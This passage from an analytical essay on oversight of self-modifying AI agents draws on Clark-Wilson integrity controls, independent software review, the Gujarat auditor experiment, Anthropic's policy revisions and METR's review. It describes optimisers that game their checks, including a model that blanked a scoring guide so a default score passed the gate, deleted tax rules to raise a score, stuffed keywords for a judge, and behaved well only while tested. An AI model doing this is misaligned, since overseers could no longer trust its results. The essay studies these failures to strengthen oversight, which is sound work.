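If the agent mistakes an announcement of a future repair for the repair itself, the central component can approve publication too early. The invariant would still hold for the recorded facts, and the log would accurately record the bad decision. The exception for flaws that are already public has the same weakness, because it depends on another recorded status. Sterling acknowledges this limit and relies on the surrounding software, which the proof does not cover, to record outside signals faithfully.

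The organisation could shorten the chain by having the central component fetch the maker's advisory itself, or by requiring a notice with the maker's digital signature. A signature would show that nobody had altered the notice on the way, but not that the repair worked, and the maker may have its own reasons for announcing a repair early. METR's reviews of Anthropic raise the same issue of recording, since they rely partly on data the company collected.

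### Several sensors, random checks and surprises

Extra sensors are most useful when the company fears that one of its sensors is broken or corrupted, but they don't help against an optimiser that behaves well only while somebody is measuring. Five more instruments in the emissions laboratory would also have recorded low emissions from the Volkswagens, because the cars ran cleanly during tests.

Random checks are cheaper than measuring everything. If the routing program gives false arrival times for a share $f$ of deliveries, and an employee phones $k$ customers chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false time is

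$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

If 5% of the times are false, 20 calls have a 64% chance of finding at least one false time, and 60 calls have a 95% chance. The calls work because they come after the delivery, when the program can no longer change what happened. A random date for the emissions test would have been far less useful, because the car could detect the test on any day.

Against that kind of optimiser, the overseer needs readings that the optimiser can't predict or recognise. A week after it announced the first violations, the EPA began using methods designed to reveal such software to test all the 2015 and 2016 diesel car models on sale in the US, according to an official release that ScienceBlog reposted. Those tests led directly to a second set of allegations in November, about models with 3.0-litre engines. Volkswagen then told the agency that all its 3.0-litre diesels in the US had contained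 the software since 2009.

Unpredictable conditions also make readings less precise. On a road trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, one of the Volkswagens averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre with a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with a standard deviation of only 0.002 for the same car in the laboratory. The noise on the road did not matter much when emissions were six times the limit, but it could easily have hidden an excess of 10%. Park and Choi avoided this problem by using the same artificial visitors in every cycle of a run. They warn that a gate that accepts only measured increases could reject real improvements when measurements are noisy.

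The delivery company faces the same trade-off. Its stored problems can reveal a 1% improvement in route length, but the program may learn to recognise them. It can't memorise real traffic in advance, so the road data avoid this problem. However, one day of rain can affect those data more than a month of better planning. It makes sense to use the stored problems for small comparisons, and the road data to look for large gaps between the program's results on those problems and its results on the road.

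Randomness can also help when the company chooses between versions. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that picks at random from the options with high readings instead of taking the highest. Suppose one of 1,000 options has a false reading, and at least 32 have readings above 0.968 out of 1. An agent that takes the highest reading could pick the false one every time. A random pick from the 32 gets it about 3% of the time, and the average true reward is still at least 0.93. This works only if false readings are rare among the high ones, which is doubtful once an agent has spent weeks searching for high readings.

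The company could check directly on the road by sending an employee out in two randomly chosen vans each week. The routing program could not identify those vans in advance, as long as nobody puts the employee's schedule in a calendar the agent can read.

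## Who may authorise a change to an invariant

The delivery company's invariant is "never deploy a version that scores below 95". If the company switched to electric vans, which can't finish some of the longer routes on one charge, about 7% of the stored problems would no longer have a valid answer, and no version could score above about 93. If nobody can change the pass mark, the company can never deploy another version, even one that fixes a serious fault. But if the agent can change the pass mark, it can lower the mark whenever a version falls short, and the rule no longer restricts the agent.

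*Explicit authorisation* is a middle course. Someone proposes a specific change, such as lowering the pass mark from 95 to 92 until the company replaces the unsolvable problems. A different, named person then approves or refuses it. The system records the proposal, the decision and the reasons, and the old rule stays in force unless that person approves the change.

The approval must name the exact change, because an approval to "adjust the tests for electric vans" would let the agent choose a pass mark of 60. The file fingerprints in L3M, described earlier, are one way to tie an approval to a specific change. The approver must be someone other than the proposer, or nobody else checks the change. The approval must be recorded so that an engineer who finds a 92 in the settings next year can tell whether it is a decision or a mistake. The change must also wait for the approval, because otherwise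 a bad version may already be on the road while the approver is still reading.

### The Clark and Wilson model

Businesses worked out most of this for their accounts. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial approaches to computer security. The military mostly wanted to keep secrets, whereas businesses worried more about people changing records through fraud or error. The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

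In their model, a *validity check* confirms that *protected data*, such as account balances, are in order at a given moment, for example that the books balance. Nobody may edit protected data directly. Users can change them only by running *permitted procedures*, such as a payment that takes money from one account and adds the same amount to another. Anything typed in from outside is untrusted until a permitted procedure has checked it.

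The reasoning is a simple induction. Let $s_0$ be the starting state of the data, and suppose it passes the check. If every permitted procedure $T$ satisfies

$$s \text{ is valid} \;\Rightarrow\; T(s) \text{ is valid},$$

then the data remain valid however many procedures people run. Nobody has to inspect every payment, but somebody has to inspect every procedure.

Certification is the inspection that confirms a procedure does what it should. The certifier also controls the list of who may run the procedure on which data, but may not run it. Otherwise, one person could certify a payment procedure with a hidden flaw and then use it to pay themselves. The computer enforces the list and keeps a log that users can add to but not alter.

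| Clark and Wilson | The delivery company |
|---|---|
| Protected data | The pass mark, the stored problems and the program in use |
| Validity check | A script confirms that the pass mark matches the last approved value and that the program in use met it |
| Permitted procedures | "Release a version" and "change the pass mark" |
| Untrusted input | The agent's new code |
| List of users | The agent may submit versions, the head of product may propose a pass mark, and a safety engineer may approve it |
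| Certifier | A second engineer, who reviews both procedures and can run neither |

*The 1987 model applied to the routing tests.*

Under this arrangement, the engineer who once lowered the pass mark in a minute can no longer do it by editing a settings file. Changing the number requires a proposal from one account and an approval from another. The head of product can still press the safety engineer to approve, and may well succeed, but the safety engineer is able to refuse, and the answer is recorded.

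Clark and Wilson recognised two weak points in their model. Two people can defeat the separation between them by conspiring, and certification depends on human judgement. A computer can perfectly enforce the list of permitted users and still run a procedure that somebody certified carelessly.

### PROCTOR

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a system that improves prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, for tasks such as reviewing contracts. PROCTOR separates duties among AI components, and no component both proposes a change and applies it. The Critic diagnoses failures, the Optimizer drafts a change to the prompt, and the Teacher grades the draft. All three are language models without tools. A fourth component, the Orchestrator, runs the tests and applies approved changes.

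Let $S$ be the current prompt, $p$ a proposed change, and $S \oplus p$ the changed prompt. The Orchestrator applies $p$ only if

$$M(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(p) = 1,$$

where $M$ is the result of the mechanical checks and $T$ is the Teacher's verdict. The checks reject a draft with more than one new example or, normally, more than two edits. They also reject drafts that tell the target model to read files or run commands, or that alter the required form of its output. The Teacher can't overrule them. The Orchestrator then tests the new prompt and keeps it only if

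$$R(S \oplus p) \geq R(S),$$

where $R$ is the share of training cases passed.

Over about fifty iterations on ten sets of cases, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. In six of these, the change had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher had approved it based on how it read, but tests then showed that it lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The count of 13 slightly favours the automatic gates because it includes an incident from an early prototype in which, by Wahi's account, the gate promoted a broken prompt and a person caught it. The figures also don't measure what separating the roles achieved, because there was no comparison with a loop in which one model did everything. They are better evidence for running a change before keeping it. Most of the sets had fewer than twenty cases, and every component came from one model family.

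The separation is also incomplete. The Orchestrator measures the results, decides whether to keep a change, and has sole write access to the prompt, so a faulty Orchestrator could do a lot of damage without proposing anything. The rules that PROCTOR enforces, such as the limit of two edits, are themselves invariants. They are part of the company's code, so the company still needs a way to authorise changes to them.

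### What an approver can see and undo

A change is easier to approve if the approver can see what it does and reverse it later. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares the parts of a long-running agent on both counts. An approver can read an edited prompt line by line and restore the old one. The approver can also read the entries in the agent's memory, but can't tell how strongly each will affect later decisions. Changes to the model's weights are the hardest to inspect, and the approver can usually only test how the model behaves.

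Tallam combines these properties in a score for how hard each part is to govern:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\, (1 - r)}{o + 0.05}.$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the part changes, $c$ is how much it affects the rest of the agent, $r$ is how reversible its changes are, and $o$ is how visible they are. All four run from 0 to 1. The score is 0.02 for the agent's written description of itself, 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weights.

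Tallam's inputs are illustrative rather than measured, so the ranking is an argument. It also depends on how the operator runs the system. For weights, Tallam sets $r$ at 0.10. An operator who saves a copy of the weights before every update might reasonably set it at 0.90, which would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.10, well below the score for memory.

In one small experiment, Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's prompt also restores its behaviour. The agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, began with a prompt that described it as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a prompt that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent then received messages from a user who wanted speed, and it could store them in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original prompt but left the memory alone.

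Another model rated the agent's answers to five difficult workplace questions from 1 to 7 for how closely they matched the decisive style. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and the messages, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that survived was therefore

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

That is a large effect, but it is hard to interpret. One of the stored messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so some of the remaining shift may be the agent doing what its user wanted. The experiment had no condition in which the agent received the same messages but kept the careful description throughout. The 0.68 figure is also rough, because the experiment used only one agent model and five questions.

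If the delivery company lowers the pass mark to 92 for a month and then restores 95, the agent's notes may still record that 92 is good enough. The proposal for a temporary change should therefore list everything the company will have to restore afterwards, including the agent's memory.

### Changes that never reach the approver

Someone can weaken an invariant without changing its wording. The company could leave "never deploy a version that scores below 95" as it is and decide that a trial on twenty vans does not count as deployment. Or an engineer could delete the ten hardest problems from the test, which makes a score of 95 easier to reach.

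In Wahi's prototype, one model rewrote the instructions of another, which rated software from 1 to 5. A gate kept whichever instructions gave ratings closest to the reference scores. The first model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The second then produced text without any ratings, and the surrounding software recorded a 3 for everything without warning. Because the reference scores tended to be near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate promoted the broken instructions. The gate's rule had not changed, but the error was now calculated from a default value that nobody had thought of as part of the test.

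A written rule can also come to differ from the enforced one. PROCTOR's shared instructions allowed four edits and three examples per change, while its mechanical checks allowed only two edits and one example. The checks were stricter, so the mismatch only wasted attempts. If the checks had been looser, they would have let through changes that the instructions forbade, while the instructions still looked strict.

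Small edits can add up too. Suppose the company exempts "recalibrations" of up to half a point from approval. Ten of them take the pass mark from 95 to 90. In general, $n$ exempt edits of size $\varepsilon$ can move a threshold by $n\varepsilon$. The remedy is to measure each edit from the last *authorised* value instead of the last value. If $m_t$ is the pass mark after edit $t$ and $m^*$ is the mark that somebody last approved, an edit is exempt only if

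$$|m_t - m^*| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The second half-point cut then needs approval. Tallam considers this kind of drift the main danger in self-modifying agents, because reasonable updates can add up to a course that was "never explicitly authorized". That is plausible, but the experiment began with one abrupt edit, so it did not test gradual drift.

Organisations can change their rules in the same ways. Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) lists dated changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In October 2024, the company disclosed there that it had replaced a test of model autonomy named in the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic thought the new test was better. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late, and the new version of the policy extended the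 evaluation interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote that defined which attackers one of its security standards had to stop. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic activated safeguards at that level the same month. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not affect the risk much. That may be right, but the amendment made the standard easier to meet without changing its name.

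A clarification can matter as much as an amendment. One threshold in the February 2026 version referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, and a model might well double productivity sooner. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress and described the edit as minor. All these changes are on the public record, so outsiders can argue about them.

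### Approvals that are only formal

An approver who has no time to test changes can follow the procedure and still contribute nothing. If the agent proposes forty changes overnight and the safety engineer has an hour for them, each one gets 90 seconds, which is enough to read a short change but not to test it. In one of Wahi's runs, diagnosing, drafting and grading a change took about 15,000 tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Testing took about 45 million. A hurried approver will be tempted to skip testing, the step that caught the Teacher's six mistakes. Limiting the number of changes, as PROCTOR does, gives the approver more time for each.

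More time does little to help an approver who has bad information. In another of Wahi's cases, a data error had labelled a contract as acceptable although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system under test correctly reported the missing clauses but was marked wrong because of the label. The optimiser therefore deleted the tax rules from the prompt, and the score improved. A diligent approver who saw only the proposed deletion and the higher score would have had good reason to approve it. Only somebody who checked the contract, or how the labels were made, could have found the problem.

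An approver may also come to rely on the optimiser's explanations. PROCTOR's Optimizer gets up to three attempts to satisfy the Teacher and retains the objections to its earlier drafts. Wahi acknowledges that a draft that succeeds on the third attempt may be better, or may just suit this Teacher better. In another case, an optimiser learned to fill every explanation with keywords that a judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but defect detection did not improve.

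The safety engineer is in a similar position if the agent writes the case for lowering the pass mark. It would help if the release procedure listed the recent versions that failed at 95 but would have passed at 92, so that somebody could try a few of their routes in a van. The engineer would then have evidence of the change's effect that doesn't depend on how well the agent argues.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

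In February 2026, Anthropic changed a central rule in its own policy. Version 3.0 removed language describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, took that language to imply that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide the safeguards.

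Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Several of the most demanding safeguards appear only among the recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

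Changes to the policy are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences. This procedure formally has every part of explicit authorisation, but it may not constrain the company very much, because the proposers and the board all belong to the company that would lose from a pause.

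The policy's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's announcement of the change (2026) described three more specific difficulties. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but could not show that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone.

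Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause unilaterally. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He thinks softer consequences make it easier to assess risk honestly. He also writes that he does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's own explanation.

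One of these judgements had become close, according to the log. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. The timing looks bad, although Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

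Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that admits to high risk and justifies deployment would get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies, and that the new reports depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Even so, they came to view the update more favourably, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

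Others objected to the breach of trust. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

The commitment always had an exception, as Anthropic's defenders can point out, but that exception later changed. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The policy's changelog lists the "most notable changes" in that version but omits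 this one. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitment was firmer than it was. On authorisation, the 2024 edit seems to me harder to defend than the 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic at least announced and explained.

Karnofsky rejects the suggestion that a company can revise such a policy whenever it likes, since this revision took about a year of effort. He would like future revisions to involve some friction, but less than that. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times in less than five months, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. Not all of these revisions gave the company more freedom, since version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

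## What a separate organisation adds

The delivery company's safety engineer can refuse to lower the pass mark, but the executives who want the launch can shrink the engineer's team or give the job to someone else. Although those executives don't employ an outside firm, whether that makes the firm safer depends on who picks it, who pays it, what it may examine, and who can cut passages from its report. A firm can be independent in some of these ways but not others.

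### Three kinds of independence

In 1993, a committee of the US National Research Council reported on how NASA developed the Space Shuttle's flight software. One chapter, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, describes how people other than the developers should check such software. Verification means checking that the software matches its specification, and validation means checking that it does its job in use. The committee called independence the most misunderstood part of this work and divided it into three kinds.

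Technical independence is the kind of independence that guards against correlated errors. It requires reviewers who did not help build the system and who form their own understanding of the problem, without influence from the developers. They should also have their own tools. If a tool such as a compiler or simulator is too expensive to duplicate, the reviewers should run extra tests on the shared one, because its faults could hide faults in the software.

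Managerial independence requires a reviewing body outside the organisations that develop the system. The reviewers decide which parts to examine, which methods to use, when to do the work (within the overall schedule), and which problems to pursue. The committee also advised them to give their findings to the developers and senior management at the same time, which gives the developers no chance to soften the findings first.

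Financial independence means someone outside the development organisations controls the reviewers' budget. Otherwise, the people running a late project can divert the money, or merely hint that they might.

An outside firm can lack any of these kinds of independence. If the delivery company's head of product chooses which routes the firm tests, the firm lacks managerial independence, even though it has its own directors. If the head of product decides every three months whether to renew the contract, the firm lacks financial independence. If the firm reviews the code with the same language model that wrote it, it lacks technical independence.

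### Four arrangements for review

The committee described four common ways to organise a review.

| Form | Where the reviewers sit | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Outside the developer, reporting to a part of the customer's organisation that is not involved in development | None of the three kinds |
| Modified | In a separate company, but directed and funded by the same organisation as the developers | Financial independence, and part of the other two |
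| Internal | In the developer's company, under different managers | Most managerial and financial independence, and some technical independence |
| Embedded | Alongside the developers, under the same level of management | Strictly speaking, all three kinds |

*The four forms of independent review in the 1993 report.*

In the classical form, the developer and the checker can have the same owner. In the committee's example, the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, one Navy laboratory wrote the software and another checked it, with separate management, funding and technical work. The form does require a customer who wants the software to work and is not building it. The delivery company has no such customer for its routing program, because it both develops and uses the program. An AI company that decides whether to release its own model also lacks one.

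The modified form keeps some independence because the reviewers work for a separate company under their own contract. In the internal form, the reviewers share a workplace culture with the developers and are likely to overlook the same things. They also face pressure from colleagues, which can make them slower to report bad news. But they already know the system, so they cost less and need less time to get started.

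Embedded reviewers use the developers' checklists and attend the same meetings. They can report a problem within hours, but they may go along with a bad group decision without noticing. The committee thought that any independence these reviewers had came only from their "diligence and integrity".

NASA combined several forms of review for the Shuttle's software. IBM, one of the companies that developed the software, had an internal review team that reported to a different part of the company from the programmers. Two outside contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, did a modified review and reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent. It occasionally reviewed other parts, but only after the Shuttle programme had identified them as pressing, so the programme partly decided what its reviewers would see.

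The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director. But it was not financially independent, because some of the money for its reviews came from the programme.

### Distance and delay

In a presentation to the committee, the US Air Force said that independent reviewers had found errors that everybody else would have missed. It also believed that developers worked more carefully when they knew a capable team would check their work. But in its experience, the further the reviewers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. The chapter gives no figures for this delay.

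The delay could be serious for the delivery company, because its agent produces a new version every night. Suppose an outside firm takes fifteen days to report a fault that the automated tests can't catch. If the company doesn't wait, the fault stays on the road for two weeks and the agent builds another fourteen versions on top of it. If it waits, it can release about two versions a month. The delay matters much less for a decision such as lowering the pass mark, which may come up only once or twice a year.

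The committee wanted independent reviewers and developers to work closely together, and considered this interaction the most valuable part of the process. But it is hard for reviewers who work this closely with developers to form their views without being influenced by them. The classical form is meant to allow both by having a separate organisation direct and pay the reviewers while they still talk often with the developers.

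NASA later wrote some of this separation into its rules. According to *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page from an earlier edition of NASA's software handbook, every sufficiently large or risky project needed an independent review, including all human space flight and any project costing more than $1 billion. A dedicated NASA facility, funded and managed separately from the project, carried out the reviews. NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance made the final decision on requests for exemption.

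Funding was again the weak point. If the review programme could not afford to cover a project that met the criteria, the project had to seek an exemption or pay for its own review, which gave the developers control of the reviewers' budget.

### How the required distance rises with the stakes

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, includes a rule for how independent an assessor must be. One such system is a controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels. The more a plant relies on a system to reduce risk, the higher the system's level and the more reliable it has to be.

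Before the hazard is present, someone independent has to judge whether the system is safe enough. A draft by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1997) sets out who may do this in two tables that follow the same pattern, one based on the safety integrity level and the other on the consequences of a failure.

| Safety integrity level | Typical consequence of failure | Minimum assessor |
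|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | Independent person |
| 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
| 3 | Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| 4 | Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

*Minimum independence of the assessor in the 1997 draft, with its two tables combined.*

Where the table gives two options, the more independent assessor is the better choice if the design or technology is new, the system is complex, or the developers have little experience with anything similar. The draft lets a company use a less independent assessor than the table recommends if it records its reasons. The 2010 edition, which is still current, seems stricter. Yokogawa, which sells such assessments, says on its page *Functional Safety Assessments* that only an independent organisation can assess a system at level 4.

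A note in the draft, however, lets a company use its own staff as the independent organisation if they are skilled in risk assessment and are separate, "by ways of management and other resources", from the people responsible for the main development. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces a later IEC explanation that repeats the note. The note can also make the rule stricter, because a small company in which everybody has worked on the product may have to look outside its own staff even for an independent *person*.

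US government guidance on mining equipment takes the same view. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the IEC's table and defines a "third party" as an organisation, division or subsidiary with separate management and resources.

The 1993 committee would classify a review that follows the note as internal. It thought that such reviewers still faced corporate profit pressures, and it associated the classical form with software whose failure could kill people. The two documents therefore disagree about whether, at the highest stakes, separate managers and budgets are enough when both groups belong to a company that gains from the same launch. The definition of organisational separation used here also requires different interests, so a subsidiary would usually fail it. Sawaf, who would not let an operator even host the governance layer of its own AI system,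 would presumably reject the note.

Companies often hire an outside assessor anyway, according to *Functional Safety*, a set of university course notes (Lundteigen, 2026). One or two people typically spend a few days preparing and another day or two visiting the site and interviewing staff. They check only a selection of the main documents.

The 1997 draft says these assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant records and equipment. At the end, they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. But the people who manage safety in the work under assessment must approve the assessment plan, including its scope. The 1993 committee would have left that choice to the reviewers.

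The standard applies to AI developers only by analogy. Lundteigen writes that the current edition does not permit AI in safety systems, partly because a trained model's specification is only implicit in its training data. Still, the IEC's reasons for choosing the more distant assessor apply to an AI agent that rewrites its own software, because such an agent is new, complex and unlike anything its developers have built before.

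The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models are more explicit about outsiders but let the developer choose them. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and allows both internal and independent external testing. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, commits signatories to using independent external evaluators in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. A developer can go without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if it looked early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the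 risk is acceptable.

### Auditors who depended on the plants they audited

A large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that a separate firm may add little when the audited company chooses and pays it. Under a 1996 scheme, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions into air and water and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. These auditors were separate firms with their own managers, but each plant picked its auditor and paid the fee. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect the plant to hire somebody else next time.

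Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's cooperation. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about the same size. One group continued to hire auditors as before. The other spent two years under new rules, which made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
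- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Technicians with no connection to the auditor measured a random sample of the same chimneys and outlets again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system had almost stopped working as a check. Auditors in the unreformed group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, but the independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they had passed 52 of every 59 plants over the limit, or 88%. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit, where an auditor would put a plausible invented number.

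The new rules, which ended the client's control over auditors' income, made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some firms worked in both groups at the same time, with the same people and instruments. They reported much more truthfully at plants under the new rules and kept falsifying readings at the others, so the difference was not due to the reformed group having more honest or more skilful auditors.

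Plants in the reformed group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on an index of several pollutants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. An honest report put them at the most risk, because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely and could close a plant. Accurate audits might have changed very little if nobody had been able to act on them.

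The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of each one. The re-checks probably had a larger effect than their number suggests. If technicians re-measure one reading in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only a $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, chance of escaping detection. But detection matters only if it has consequences for the auditor, and under the old system the auditor was paid by the person most likely to be annoyed by an accurate reading.

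In Gujarat, the auditors recorded wrong numbers for the plants, so the plants did not need to deceive any instruments. This failure differs from the Volkswagen case, in which an independent regulator took accurate readings from a car whose software detected the test.

Some of the reform would be easy to copy. An association of delivery companies could collect a levy, keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each member at random. The re-checks are harder to apply to advanced AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney on the same afternoon, and the law sets a limit in milligrams. No instrument measures the probability that a model will sabotage its developer's research, so two honest evaluators can reach different answers, and it is hard to pay either of them for accuracy.

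### METR inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside review of an AI company so far took place in the autumn of 2026. METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose earlier reviews of Anthropic appear above, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to find problems in each one.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It also lists what it thinks evaluators need, including expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially.

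Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The assessment lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

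This was a big change from METR's previous review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report and called their review relatively lightweight.

The arrangement does not fit any of the 1993 committee's four forms. METR's staff sat among the developers, as embedded reviewers do, which should have reduced the delay that the Air Force described. But they answered to METR's managers. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. So Anthropic's models probably helped to analyse the evidence about Anthropic. The committee wanted reviewers to test this sort of shared tool separately.

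### What METR concluded

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is an index in which Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

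METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The disagreement was partly about the phrase "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version used that phrase to qualify its statement that AI was making research significantly faster. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the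 private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The uncertainty on the index alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. Yet "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds like a settled answer, and Anthropic's policy uses two years of progress in one as a threshold. The public sentence was not false, because it matched the company's best estimate, but readers had no way to discover how close that estimate was to the threshold or that the company itself was unsure.

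Anthropic's staff had both versions and could have made the same comparison, and some of them may well have noticed the problem. The outside body could also publish the problem without the agreement of the people who wrote the report. METR had used this freedom before, when it wrote in its review of the February risk report that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected in particular to a staff survey, which provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small and its questions were loosely framed.

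### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, which directly affects how worried people should be.

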